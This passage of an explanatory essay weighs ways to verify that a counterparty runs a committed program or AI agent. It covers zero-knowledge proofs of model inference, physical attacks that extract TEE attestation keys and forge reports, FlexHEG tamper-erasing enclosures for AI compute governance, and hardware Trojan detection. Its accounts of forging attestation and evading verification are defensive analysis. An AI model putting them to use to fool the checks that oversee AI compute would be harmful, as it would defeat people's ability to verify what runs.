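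But if Rose is a state, or is backed by one, and the manufacturer is subject to that state's laws, the state could order the manufacturer to certify a public key whose private half Rose holds. She could then sign a report that any software was running, without using a genuine chip. Bill would find a valid signature, a fresh nonce, a certificate from the manufacturer and a measurement that matches the published build. Birkholz and colleagues warn of the same kind of failure in factories. If nobody protects the path by which public keys reach the endorser, an attacker may get the endorser to endorse a key that the attacker controls. If the factory generates private keys outside the chips, it can also keep copies. Encrypting those keys doesn't remove the problem, because someone must then protect the encryption keys.

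This matters if Bill needs a test that no more than about 17% of cheats can pass, as he did when he risked 11 points to gain 2. If he thinks 30% of cheats could get the manufacturer's help, he should expect at least 30% to pass, however well the engineers have protected the chip. A pass then multiplies his odds by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, but he needs a factor of 5.5. If every cheat could get that help, a pass would not change his odds.

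Suppose instead that Rose's chip comes from Bill's country. Bill has less reason to doubt the certificates, but Rose has to keep her secrets on a chip whose maker answers to Bill's government. That government might have arranged a way to read the secrets or disable the chip. Rose also needs evidence about Bill's program, so he would have to take the same risk with a chip from her country. A manufacturer in a third country would help only if both sides believed that neither could pressure it. Even if the chip's design were published, someone would still have to check that the finished chip matched it and that the key was generated as claimed.

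### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Bill can check a proof of computation without trusting Rose's machine. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim for a neural network as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the procedure, W the weights, x the input, r a seed for any random choices, and y the output. Rose publishes a short commitment to W, similar to the hash commitments described earlier. She later sends Bill the output with a proof that the committed weights produce it.

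*Bionetta* (2025) lists the usual requirements for a proof system. The system must be complete, meaning the check always accepts a valid proof, and sound, meaning the check rejects an invalid proof with overwhelming probability. It should be succinct, meaning the proof is very small compared with the computation. If it is also zero-knowledge, the proof reveals nothing about the prover's private values.

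*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the building blocks that recur in proofs about neural networks. Rose first writes the computation as a set of equations, with a variable for every intermediate value, and commits to all the values. If a function is awkward to express in equations, she shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication and addition, which many systems prove using a method called sumcheck.

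Suppose Rose claims that g(a, b) = 2ab + 3a + b adds up to 10 over the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1. Bill could add the four values himself (0, 1, 3 and 6), but a real computation may have billions. So Rose sums over b alone and sends him the result, 8a + 1. At a = 0 and a = 1 this gives 1 and 9, which add up to 10 as she claimed. Bill then picks a random number for a, say 5, and the formula gives 41. Rose now sends g(5, b), which is 11b + 15. At b = 0 and b = 1 this gives 15 and 26, which add up to 41. Bill picks 7 for b, gets 92 from the formula, and works out g(5, 7) directly. It is also 92, so he accepts.

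If Rose had claimed a total of 11, she would have needed a false first formula, such as 9a + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so her formula is almost certainly wrong at a random a. At a = 5 it gives 46 instead of 41, and she needs another false formula to support that value. When Bill finally works out g himself, he will almost certainly find that his value differs from hers. Each round halves the number of cases, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms.

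In a real proof, Rose opens her commitment at the last point, so Bill doesn't have to redo the work. The random numbers usually come from hashing everything she has sent so far, which lets her produce the whole proof alone and lets anyone check it later. In Solberg's system, the numbers come from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values, and a cheat's chance of passing off a false claim in any round is at most about 2⁻¹⁰³, assuming an idealised hash function.

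Whatever computer Rose uses, and even if she tampers with it or controls its manufacturer, she has no practical way to make a proof of a false statement that passes Bill's arithmetic check. Bill still has to trust the cryptography and his own copy of the checking program, and the equations have to describe the computation correctly.

Proof systems use arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, so if the prime were 7, then 3 + 5 and 1 would count as equal. If a value in the equations can grow past the prime, a cheat may be able to pass off a wrong result as correct, so Solberg proves limits on the size of every quantity in the system. Some proof systems are also vulnerable through their setup. Groth16, which *Bionetta* uses, starts from parameters made with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Two parties who distrust each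 other would do better with a system based only on hash functions, which has no such secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs let Rose keep her program private. If it contains the lowest price she would accept, she can commit to the program and prove that it accepts Bill's offer without revealing that price. Solberg's system is not zero-knowledge, and it would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. But if Bill can't see the program, he needs another reason to think that Rose committed to one he would want. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier compares the commitment to the weights with the identity of the model the provider announced. Bill can then tell that Rose used that model, but not whether the model is good.

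### What the proofs cost

According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a general-purpose proof system takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as running the program. This hardly matters for a short program. If CliqueBot takes a millisecond to compare two files, proving the comparison would take at most about 17 minutes.

Researchers have built specialised proof systems for large neural networks, but proving a computation still usually takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. In the figures that Xia and colleagues collected, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

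The newest systems are much faster. Solberg proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Proving 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds.

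Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic. It proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. On one Nvidia H100, it processes about 111 tokens a second in windows of 1,024, and each proof is about 18.8 MB. By default, though, a proof confirms only the single token after the window, while Solberg's proof covers a whole reply, including where it stops.

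*zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns proofs about training. The prover commits to a released model's weights once and reuses that commitment in later audits. Proving the training itself is still slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of adjusting a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

Proofs also restrict what Rose can run. Ordinary neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so their results can change with the order in which the hardware adds them. A proof requires one exact answer, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version is therefore a different program, and Rose would have to publish and use that version.

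Anchuri and colleagues cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. Rose commits to every intermediate value in the network. Bill picks one value in the output and checks that it follows from the true weights and the values that feed into it. He then picks one of those values at random and checks it the same way, and continues back to the input. Checking scattered values doesn't work well, because a substituted model's values tend to differ only in the late layers.

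In experiments by Anchuri and colleagues, the check always caught a substituted model that behaved very differently, and several natural ways of forging the values also failed. But nobody has proved that a cleverer forgery would fail. They recommend the method when a client makes many queries or when cheats face penalties, but neither condition helps Bill much against a single decisive act.

### From a proved output to an act

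Suppose Rose sends Bill a valid proof that her published program returns "cooperate" when given the text of his program. She has proved a fact about a calculation, like 7 × 8 = 56. That fact would be just as true if she had run the program only to make the proof, so Stiennon's objection still applies.

Rose can also choose which proofs to show. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for confirming that an output came from a particular AI agent when someone else operates the computer it runs on. The method works for outputs that reach the verifier, but the operator can still delay or suppress outputs, or pass on only the ones it likes.

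If the program makes random choices and Rose picks the seed, she can also search for a seed that produces the output she wants. If the program cooperates only 5% of the time, she can try 100 seeds, with a better than 99% chance that at least one gives "cooperate", and send Bill a valid proof for that seed. Solberg prevents this by deriving the seed from a random number that the client supplies. Bill and Rose must also fix the input in advance, or she can search over inputs in the same way.

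A proof binds Rose only if whatever controls her assets acts on it. One candidate is a smart contract, a program that a network of computers runs jointly and that can hold money. The contract can check the proof and pay out according to the proved output. If it also takes Rose's deposit when no proof arrives by a deadline, she can't escape by staying silent. Bill and Rose have to trust the network, and the contract can only hold assets that the network controls. A TEE that holds the only key to an account can do a similar job, but Bill then has to trust the manufacturer again.

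| | Remote attestation | Proof of computation |
|---|---|---|
| What Bill learns | A chip with a certified key signed a report, after he sent his nonce, that the machine had loaded software with a certain measurement | A program that Rose committed to gives a certain output for a certain input |
| Whom or what he trusts | The manufacturer and its factory, the chip's ability to keep its key from Rose, the source of the reference value, and his checking software | The cryptography, the equations that describe the program, his checking software and, in some systems, whoever set up the parameters |
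| What it costs | A special chip but little extra computing, and some disclosure about Rose's machine | About 41 to 50 times the original computation in Solberg's tests, often 1,000 times or more, and up to 1,000,000 times with general-purpose systems |

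## What fails when the other side has physical access?

Bill can rely on a signed report from Rose's machine only if she cannot extract the signing key from her own chip. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access can extract attestation keys from Intel's current server processors and other secret keys from AMD's, using equipment costing less than $1,000.

### An owner with time and a motive

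Manufacturers offer TEEs as protection from the machine's owner. A typical customer wants to process medical records on computers rented from a cloud company without letting that company read the records. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the technology as letting one party run the chip, another secure it, and a third control the data.

A cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines, because it has contracts to honour and thousands of other customers to lose. To attack one, its employees would have to take equipment past guards and cameras and attach it to a working server, and several people would probably know. Flashbots, which runs TEE services for cryptocurrency traders, concedes in *Mind the Gap* that for these reasons physical access barely matters in ordinary business. It matters much more among Flashbots' own users, who are often anonymous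 and compete with each other for money.

Rose owns the machine, keeps it in her building, and is the party whose conduct is in question. She gains if Bill believes a false report. She can buy several identical machines and practise attacking them for months without having to hide it. An ordinary attestation report contains no evidence of location, so Bill can't tell from it whether the machine is in her basement or a guarded data centre.

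### The attacks of 2025

At the end of September 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published the WireTap attack, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM. Intel acknowledged that an attacker with direct access to the hardware could use either attack against anything that SGX protects, including the attestation keys. Both attacks affected Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledged that a privileged attacker with physical access could also compromise virtual machines under SEV-SNP.

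Those machines used an older type of memory than the newest processors do. Four weeks later, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers published TEE.fail, which extended their work to Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The attack works against both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported. It also defeats Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, because that protection relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. With the stolen attestation keys, an attacker can run an AI model without TEE protection while the attestation reports show that it is protected.

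The researchers tried forged reports on real verifiers. Two of these trials appear in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer whose company is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that gives a secret value only to machines with a valid report, and received the secret. The TEE.fail team signed a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's checking process accepted the signature at its highest level of trust. Bill would have rejected that report, because its measurements matched no published program, but the team could just as easily have copied in measurements that did.

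These networks are probably the closest real parallel to Bill and Rose, since strangers hold the machines and have money at stake. After the attacks, every network that published a response either already had controls on who could join beyond requiring a valid report, or added some.

### One key is enough

Each affected Intel platform has its own attestation key, so extracting one key does not reveal the others. But as Keysight's *Security Highlight* explains, a verifier can't know whether the key that signed a report has leaked, so one successful attack casts doubt on reports from every machine of that type.

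Once Rose has copied the key from one processor, she can sign false reports on an ordinary laptop, and Bill can't tell them from true ones. She could do the same if a corrupt manufacturer had certified a key for her.

Having the program generate its own key inside the TEE no longer helps, because Rose can forge a report certifying a public key whose private half is on her laptop. Bill would then encrypt his messages to Rose herself, and she could empty the account that he thought only the published program could use. Intel can revoke a key that it knows has leaked, but Rose has no reason to tell anyone. She could also sell forged reports to people who have never tampered with hardware themselves.

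The equipment is cheap compared with what many deals are worth. In the cap game, Rose gets 5 points by cheating a trusting Bill and 3 by being honest. If each point is worth $500, the extra 2 points pay for the equipment in a single deal, and she can reuse the key in the next one.

Bill risked 11 points to gain 2, so he needed a probability of 0.85 that Rose was honest. Starting from 0.5, that required a test that no more than about 17% of cheats could pass. If 90% of cheats with a machine on their own premises would forge the report, a pass raises the probability to about 0.53 at most.

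### Outside the threat model

A threat model states which attacks a product should resist and whom its users have to trust. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption had never covered such attacks, as it had stated in 2021. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD also announced, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

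*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, defends this position. Users of SEV-SNP have to trust whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically, so the 2025 results "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave such attacks outside the model. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about why people buy the technology, but the manufacturers are right that their technical documents don't promise this protection. Bill doesn't need to settle the argument, because even on the manufacturers' account he can rely on a report only if the host hasn't physically attacked the hardware, and here the host is Rose, whose honesty he is trying to test.

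The manufacturers' position changed only a little in 2026. In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described an attack that needs physical access and could let an attacker run code on the security processor, whose firmware every SEV-SNP user has to trust. AMD still considered the attack outside its threat model, but this time it supplied firmware fixes for several generations of its server processors.

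Intel's and AMD's confidential computing defenses can't stop DDRop, an attack that a group from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026. The equipment costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs only brief physical access. The group took full control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX and forged attestation reports, while the effect on AMD SEV-SNP was more limited. The weakness is in the hardware, so a simple software patch isn't feasible. Intel and AMD again replied that the attack was outside their threat models.

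New processors could resist such physical attacks, but Sakurai writes in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that it is unrealistic to wait for them. An earlier version of SGX for consumer computers resisted the 2025 attacks, but it was discontinued partly because it performed poorly.

Rose may not even need to open the case. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a flaw in AMD machines that let a malicious host forge reports by altering the motherboard's firmware. AMD's threat model covers this attack because AMD assumes the host controls that firmware. Bill can expect AMD to repair flaws like Fabricked, but not attacks that need physical access.

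### Moving the machine to neutral ground

Intel advises anyone who relies on a report to find out how well the machine is physically protected. For Bill, this could mean asking Rose to run the program in somebody else's building. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a host with no reason to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies, which guard their data centres tightly and often keep the locations secret. Bill would then need evidence that the program is running there.

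*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) presents a method for this called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). Most of the team work at Flashbots, which needs such a method for its own services. The server has a TPM as well as a TEE, and the cloud company certifies the TPM's key. Rose's program puts a hash of that key into the report that the processor signs. Bill sends fresh nonces and gets back one report from the processor and one from the TPM. He checks that the hash in the processor's report matches the TPM's key, and that the two reports give the same measurements for any software they both cover.

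These checks are meant to catch Rose if she runs the program on a machine in her basement and rents a server in a real data centre just to supply the TPM reports. The processor's report would then name the wrong TPM. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's cloud with Intel TDX and formally proved that the method resists such tricks under their assumptions.

Sakurai proposes a lighter method. Every processor in the main TEE systems has a unique number, which Bill can read from the report or from the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation that houses the machines signs a certificate for each number, and Bill checks that the number in this certificate matches the one he read. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel processors. It works even if Rose has extracted a key from a processor of her own, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to her processor's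 number, which the organisation never certified.

Intel is preparing something similar. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Flashbots reports that Google already has a public registry where a verifier can look up a processor's number to learn whether Google owns the machine.

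With all these methods, Bill has to trust the company that runs the data centre as well as the chip's manufacturer. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because they assume the company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This seems reasonable if Bill and Rose are two small firms. If Bill thinks 10% of cheats could get the company's help and no other trick would work, a pass multiplies his odds by nearly 10, well above the 5.5 he needs.

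The person checking the reports also depends on the company's records. Flashbots points out that a stolen machine can keep producing acceptable reports until its certificate expires or the company revokes it. A dishonest operator could also hand certified machines to an accomplice without resetting them.

Governments can put pressure on data centres too. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the company to tell its customer. The paper infers that a government could also force an operator to interfere with the systems around a TEE. That goes further than demanding records, but a state that is itself a negotiating party might well try it.

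The methods don't help if Rose owns the data centre, as a government or a large AI company might. She would then sign the certificate herself, and Bill would learn from it that the machine belongs to Rose, which is what worried him already. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project from the paper of that name, avoids relying on a single owner. Several organisations keep a joint register of machines and their locations, and a majority must approve each entry. So far only its most basic level operates, in which people confirm in person that a particular provider controls a machine.

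### Reports from several manufacturers

Bill could instead require Rose to run the program on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and accept a decision only if both machines produce it and both reports are valid. He would then be trusting that at least one of the two manufacturers is honest and that Rose can't break its chip.

This works well against a corrupt manufacturer. If 30% of cheats could get help from Intel and, independently, 30% could get help from AMD, only 9% could get help from both, which is below Bill's limit of 17%.

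Requiring reports from both an Intel and an AMD machine works less well if Rose has both machines in her building. The same team broke into TEEs from both companies with the same kind of equipment, and DDRop affects both. Rose would still have to forge an AMD report, which may be harder than forging an Intel one, but a cheat who can forge one can very likely forge the other. The chances of forging each report are no longer independent, so Bill can't multiply them. Adding a report from an Nvidia graphics processor would help even less, since Nvidia's protection relies on a TEE in an Intel or AMD processor.

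Bill gains more if different operators in different countries run the machines, because a single honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But secrets become less safe, because any operator who holds a copy can leak it. If Rose's program contains the worst deal she would accept, any of five operators could reveal it. The parties could split the secret so that no operator holds all of it, but computing on the pieces takes more time and network traffic.

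### Enclosures that erase their keys

Bill might also let Rose keep the machine if she couldn't open it without destroying the key. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), mainly so that countries could verify agreements about AI. The device is meant to serve as the trusted third party that international agreements usually lack.

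*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which a sealed enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a second processor that checks and signs claims about what the chip does. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. Rose would have to get through the enclosure before attempting anything like the 2025 attacks.

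The second processor can also block computations that break agreed rules. A set number of authorised parties must sign any change to those rules. If Bill and Rose are the only authorised parties and both must sign, neither can change the rules alone. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the chips could stop working unless they receive an update every few months. Bill could then shut down Rose's chips by refusing to sign the update. As a safeguard, they would let any chip return to a basic set of rules that everyone had permanently approved.

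The agreement determines how strong the enclosure must be. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for verifying claims, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. A guarantee about future use of the chips requires an enclosure that disables a chip before an attacker can get around the rules.

The standard for verifying claims is too weak for Bill, because Rose needs only one key to forge the report he is waiting for, and he won't know a seal is broken unless somebody checks it. The standard suits a limit on training large AI models because that training takes huge numbers of chips, so a country gains very little by breaking into one chip.

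Erasing the key would protect Bill better, but Rose could keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of extracting the key before the enclosure erases it, she has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once with 100 enclosures. Bill can make this harder by keeping a list of every enclosure and its public key. Each failed attempt would leave a device that could no longer sign, and Rose would have to explain why so many of hers had stopped working.

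FlexHEG replaces trust in Rose with trust in the enclosure's designers, the factories that make it and the parties that approve its updates. Petrie and colleagues want an entirely open design and a supply chain that all sides can monitor, for instance through random inspections. In 2024 they were confident that some version was feasible but unsure how secure it could be, and they expected development to take several years. They planned a prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit and was not intended to meet all the security requirements.

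Another line of research would avoid storing a key by having the chip regenerate it each time from tiny physical variations in its own silicon, which probing tends to destroy. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the project to build such a signing device will take four years.

### Which evidence survives

Physical access weakens any evidence that depends on keeping a secret from Rose inside her own machine. Attestation reports depend on the secrecy of the signing key, and so do messages that Bill trusts because of a report on the program that sent them. Logs signed and dated by Rose's chip have the same weakness, because with the key she could write a whole log afterwards and choose its dates.

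Bill's secrets are also at risk. If he has sent the lowest price he would accept to a program in Rose's TEE, she may be able to read it, and he can't take it back. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that AI agents could inspect each other's copies in a sealed box. If that box were one of today's TEEs in Rose's building, she might be able to see the copies inside.

A cryptographic proof remains just as reliable when Rose has physical access to the hardware, because its reliability never depended on hiding anything from her. A hash commitment also remains binding once Bill has stored the hash on his own computer, since taking her machine apart doesn't help Rose find a different file that matches it. Bill should therefore ask for the hash before the event and not accept one that was supposedly recorded by her chip at the time. Rose's ordinary signature still shows that she vouched for a file,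 and records of network traffic can still serve as evidence if somebody else collected them outside her building.

Most of this surviving evidence is about files and calculations. Bill can still know which program Rose published and what it returns for a given input, but he has lost his only technical evidence that her machine runs it. He can still rely on a smart contract that holds her deposit, but not on an account whose key is supposed to be locked inside a chip she owns.

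## Can a published design show what a finished chip does?

Bill has to trust the chip and its manufacturer whether he relies on a signed report, a sealed enclosure or a machine in a neutral building. He would depend less on the manufacturer if it published the chip's design and he could check that the finished chip matched. Programmers who publish source code face a similar problem in showing that the finished program matches it, and they have better tools for doing so.

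### Source code and the program that runs

A program called a compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. To check which file Rose's machine has loaded, Bill can compile her published source code himself and compare the hash of the result with the hash of her file. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible. For example, a compiler may record the time or the name of the folder it ran in, and one such difference changes the hash. Until programmers remove these differences, Bill can't tell whether a mismatch means that Rose's file was built from different source code.

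If the hashes match and Bill trusts the compiler, he knows that the file came from the published code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can insert instructions that appear nowhere in a program's source code. He altered a compiler for the C programming language so that it recognised the source code of the Unix operating system's login program and produced a version that accepted either the correct password or one that he knew.

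Anyone reading the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this. But the C compiler is itself a C program, so each version compiles the next. Thompson made the compiler recognise its own source code too, and insert both alterations when compiling it. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source code. The altered compiler would insert them again when it compiled the clean source code.

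Reproducible builds don't expose this trick. If Bill and Rose both use the altered compiler, they get identical login programs with the same hidden password.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) uses a second compiler to check whether a suspect compiler matches its source code. Suppose Bill has a compiler he suspects and the source code that supposedly produced it. He compiles this source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler differs from the suspect file, because the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave as the source code specifies. Bill then uses it to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains only what its source code specifies, this second result should match it exactly, because two programs with the same behaviour have translated the same text. If the suspect compiler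 contains hidden alterations, the two files will differ.

The unrelated compiler may have faults, or even a back door, as long as it doesn't insert the same alterations when it compiles this particular source code. Bill could write a simple one himself. A match shows only that the file corresponds to the suspect compiler's source code, so he still has to read that code.

Thompson warned that such alterations are harder to find in lower-level code, and that a well-hidden one in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". Bill can test a compiler at home because a copy of a file is identical to the original. Since he can't copy Rose's chip, he or someone he trusts has to examine the chip itself to find out whether it matches its design.

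### From logic to layout

Flashbots' *ZTEE* describes how a design becomes a chip and who controls each step. Engineers first describe the chip's logic in code. One line might specify that an output is off if inputs A and B are both on, or if C and D are. Designers can share this code much as programmers share software, but they often license parts of it from other companies, commonly the memory controller and the clock, and can't publish those parts. According to *Open-source PDKs and EDA tooling recommendations* (Multanen, Karkee and colleagues, 2026), suppliers deliver such parts as code, as an optimised list of gates or as a finished layout. A designer who buys a finished layout may never see the code behind it.

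Software then turns the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. The designer can usually publish the netlist too, again without the licensed parts.

Next, other software arranges the gates on the chip and draws the wires. The result is the layout, which has one drawing for each layer the factory prints. To make a layout, the designer needs the factory's process design kit, which contains design rules, electrical models and ready-made gates called standard cells. Most factories keep these kits secret because they reveal how the manufacturing process works. The factories' confidentiality agreements also cover any layout made with the kit. A company can therefore own every line of its chip's logic and still be unable to publish the layout. Bill needs the layout most, because it shows which shapes he should see under a microscope.

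Even willing designers struggle to share their work. *Democratizing Silicon* (Benini, Gürkaynak and Wallentowitz, 2026) gives the example of a clock circuit that Benini helped design in 2016. To share it with someone who asks, the designers need permission from the factory, the owner of the standard cells and the vendor of the design software, since most academic licences forbid them to pass on the software's output. Getting permission takes six months on average, and the designers have to start again for each new recipient.

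Bill also has to worry about the design software. As in Thompson's trick, a program that turns code into a layout could add gates that the code doesn't contain. Commercial licences cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year, and the vendors don't publish their source code. Open-source alternatives exist, but Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* notes that factories still require a final check with a proprietary tool. That check is less of a problem, since Bill can compare the layout before and after it.

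Secrecy can help a chip earn a security certificate. Flashbots points out that under Common Criteria, the standard used to evaluate almost all secure hardware, evaluators give credit for keeping the design confidential. Secrecy slows attackers down, but it prevents Bill from checking the design.

### What factories have opened

The most advanced process Flashbots names with an open design kit is 130 nm. The figure is now more of a label than a measurement, but a smaller number means a denser chip, and the newest processes are at about 2 nm. Making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost about 20 times as much, say $100 instead of $5, and the chip is five to ten times worse in power and speed. Bill and Rose could easily afford that for a valuable deal, so the lack of speed would probably trouble them more than the price.

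Little had changed by the spring of 2026. In April, Benini and colleagues listed three open kits that designers could use, two at 130 nm and one at 180 nm. In May, Multanen and colleagues also counted three manufacturers. Google had announced an open kit at 90 nm, and Flashbots had considered it realistic to expect some kits near 28 nm within two years, but neither list includes a kit at 90 nm or near 28 nm.

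The closest thing to an advance is a 55 nm kit that ICsprout, a Chinese factory, released in October 2025. ICsprout calls the kit a preview and forbids its use for commercial mass production. According to the maintainers' announcement, ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025), the first release left out the layout files of the standard cells, which are the drawings Bill would compare with his images.

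Engineers can nevertheless build a useful computer using open logic, open design software and an open design kit. Benini and colleagues present one example, Basilisk, a 130 nm chip about five times as large as earlier chips made this way. It runs Linux at 62 MHz, which is fast enough to compare two program texts, as CliqueBot does, or to check a signature.

Basilisk could not run a large neural network at a useful speed. It reads external memory at 154 megabytes a second, so reading a model with 32 billion one-byte weights once would take about three and a half minutes, and an ordinary language model needs all its weights for every token. The Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* (2026) reports that IHP, the German institute behind one of the 130 nm kits, released an open kit in 2026 for assembling several small chips into one system. This may allow larger open systems, but it doesn't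 make the individual chips denser.

Bill might therefore ask for an open chip only for the component where he needs it most, the one that holds the signing key and measures the software. OpenTitan is an open design for this kind of component, called a root of trust. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale, and that Google expected to use it in its data centres later in the year. Nuvoton makes the chip. Anyone can read the design's logic, and the project runs more than 40,000 tests on it every night.

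OpenTitan's public design leaves out parts of the finished chip, so an earlier announcement, Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), went too far in promising "a fully transparent design and origin". lowRISC, the non-profit company that looks after the project, explains that anyone building such a chip also needs analog circuits (including the source of randomness), memories, power circuits and software that belong to manufacturers and factories. Flashbots also lists OpenTitan among the projects that keep their layouts closed. Bill can study what the chip should do, but he has no complete public layout to compare the finished chip with.

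Independent testing fills only part of the gap. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how a German laboratory attacked production chips with lasers and tried to extract their keys from physical side effects of their computations. Such tests measure how well the chip resists someone in Rose's position, but they don't establish that the factory built the published design and nothing else.

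A factory that won't publish a layout could show it to a few outsiders. Flashbots proposes that these outsiders confirm that the layout follows from the published netlist and that an image of a real chip matches the layout. Everyone else could then compare other chips with that image. Bill would have to trust at least one of these outsiders, even though the factory chose them. A cryptographic proof could replace them, but it would need a great deal of computation. The factory may refuse both arrangements, because publishing an image that provably matches the layout gives away much of what the factory wants to hide.

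### Comparing a chip with its layout

A hardware Trojan is a hidden change that makes a chip behave differently from its stated design. It might leak a key or switch off a protection. To look for one, an examiner removes the packaging, grinds or etches away the chip one layer at a time, and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the layout.

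Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested this method on chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team had both the layouts and the finished chips. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the layouts instead, creating mismatches with the chips. The examiners then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

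The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one at 90, 65 and 40 nm. The three they missed were all at 28 nm, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of standard cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The researchers reasonably call this a very good rate, but at roughly one false alarm per 3,000 cells, an unaltered chip with 300,000 cells would raise about 100. Bill therefore can't treat every alarm as a failed test, and someone has to re-examine each marked cell to decide whether it shows a Trojan, some dirt or a poor photograph.

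The result is encouraging for open chips, whose 130 nm features are larger than any in the study. It is weaker evidence that the method would catch a determined cheat. The examiners photographed the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, so finding a change confined to the wiring above would require more images. Moos chose the changes to test the method, whereas a cheat who had read the study would choose a kind the software tends to miss.

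An examiner who compares perfect photographs of a chip with its published layout may still miss a change that leaves the layout intact. A transistor's behaviour depends on its shape and on its doping, the small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon. A factory can alter the doping to make some transistors behave differently without adding a gate or moving a wire.

Sources disagree about how hard such changes are to detect. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nacicankaya calls them nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, while Flashbots reports that destructive examination has detected them. Both may be right, because images made for comparing shapes may not reveal differences in doping. A clean result is therefore evidence only about the kinds of change that the examination could have revealed, and Bill should ask which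 kinds those are.

It would be better to examine, without damaging it, the chip that Rose will use. X-rays can produce excellent images, but Flashbots notes that the most advanced method needs a machine the size of a building. A cheaper method called IRIS shines infrared light through the back of the chip. The light passes through silicon but not metal, so it shows roughly where the chip has transistors and where it is empty. IRIS can't show how the deeper layers connect the transistors.

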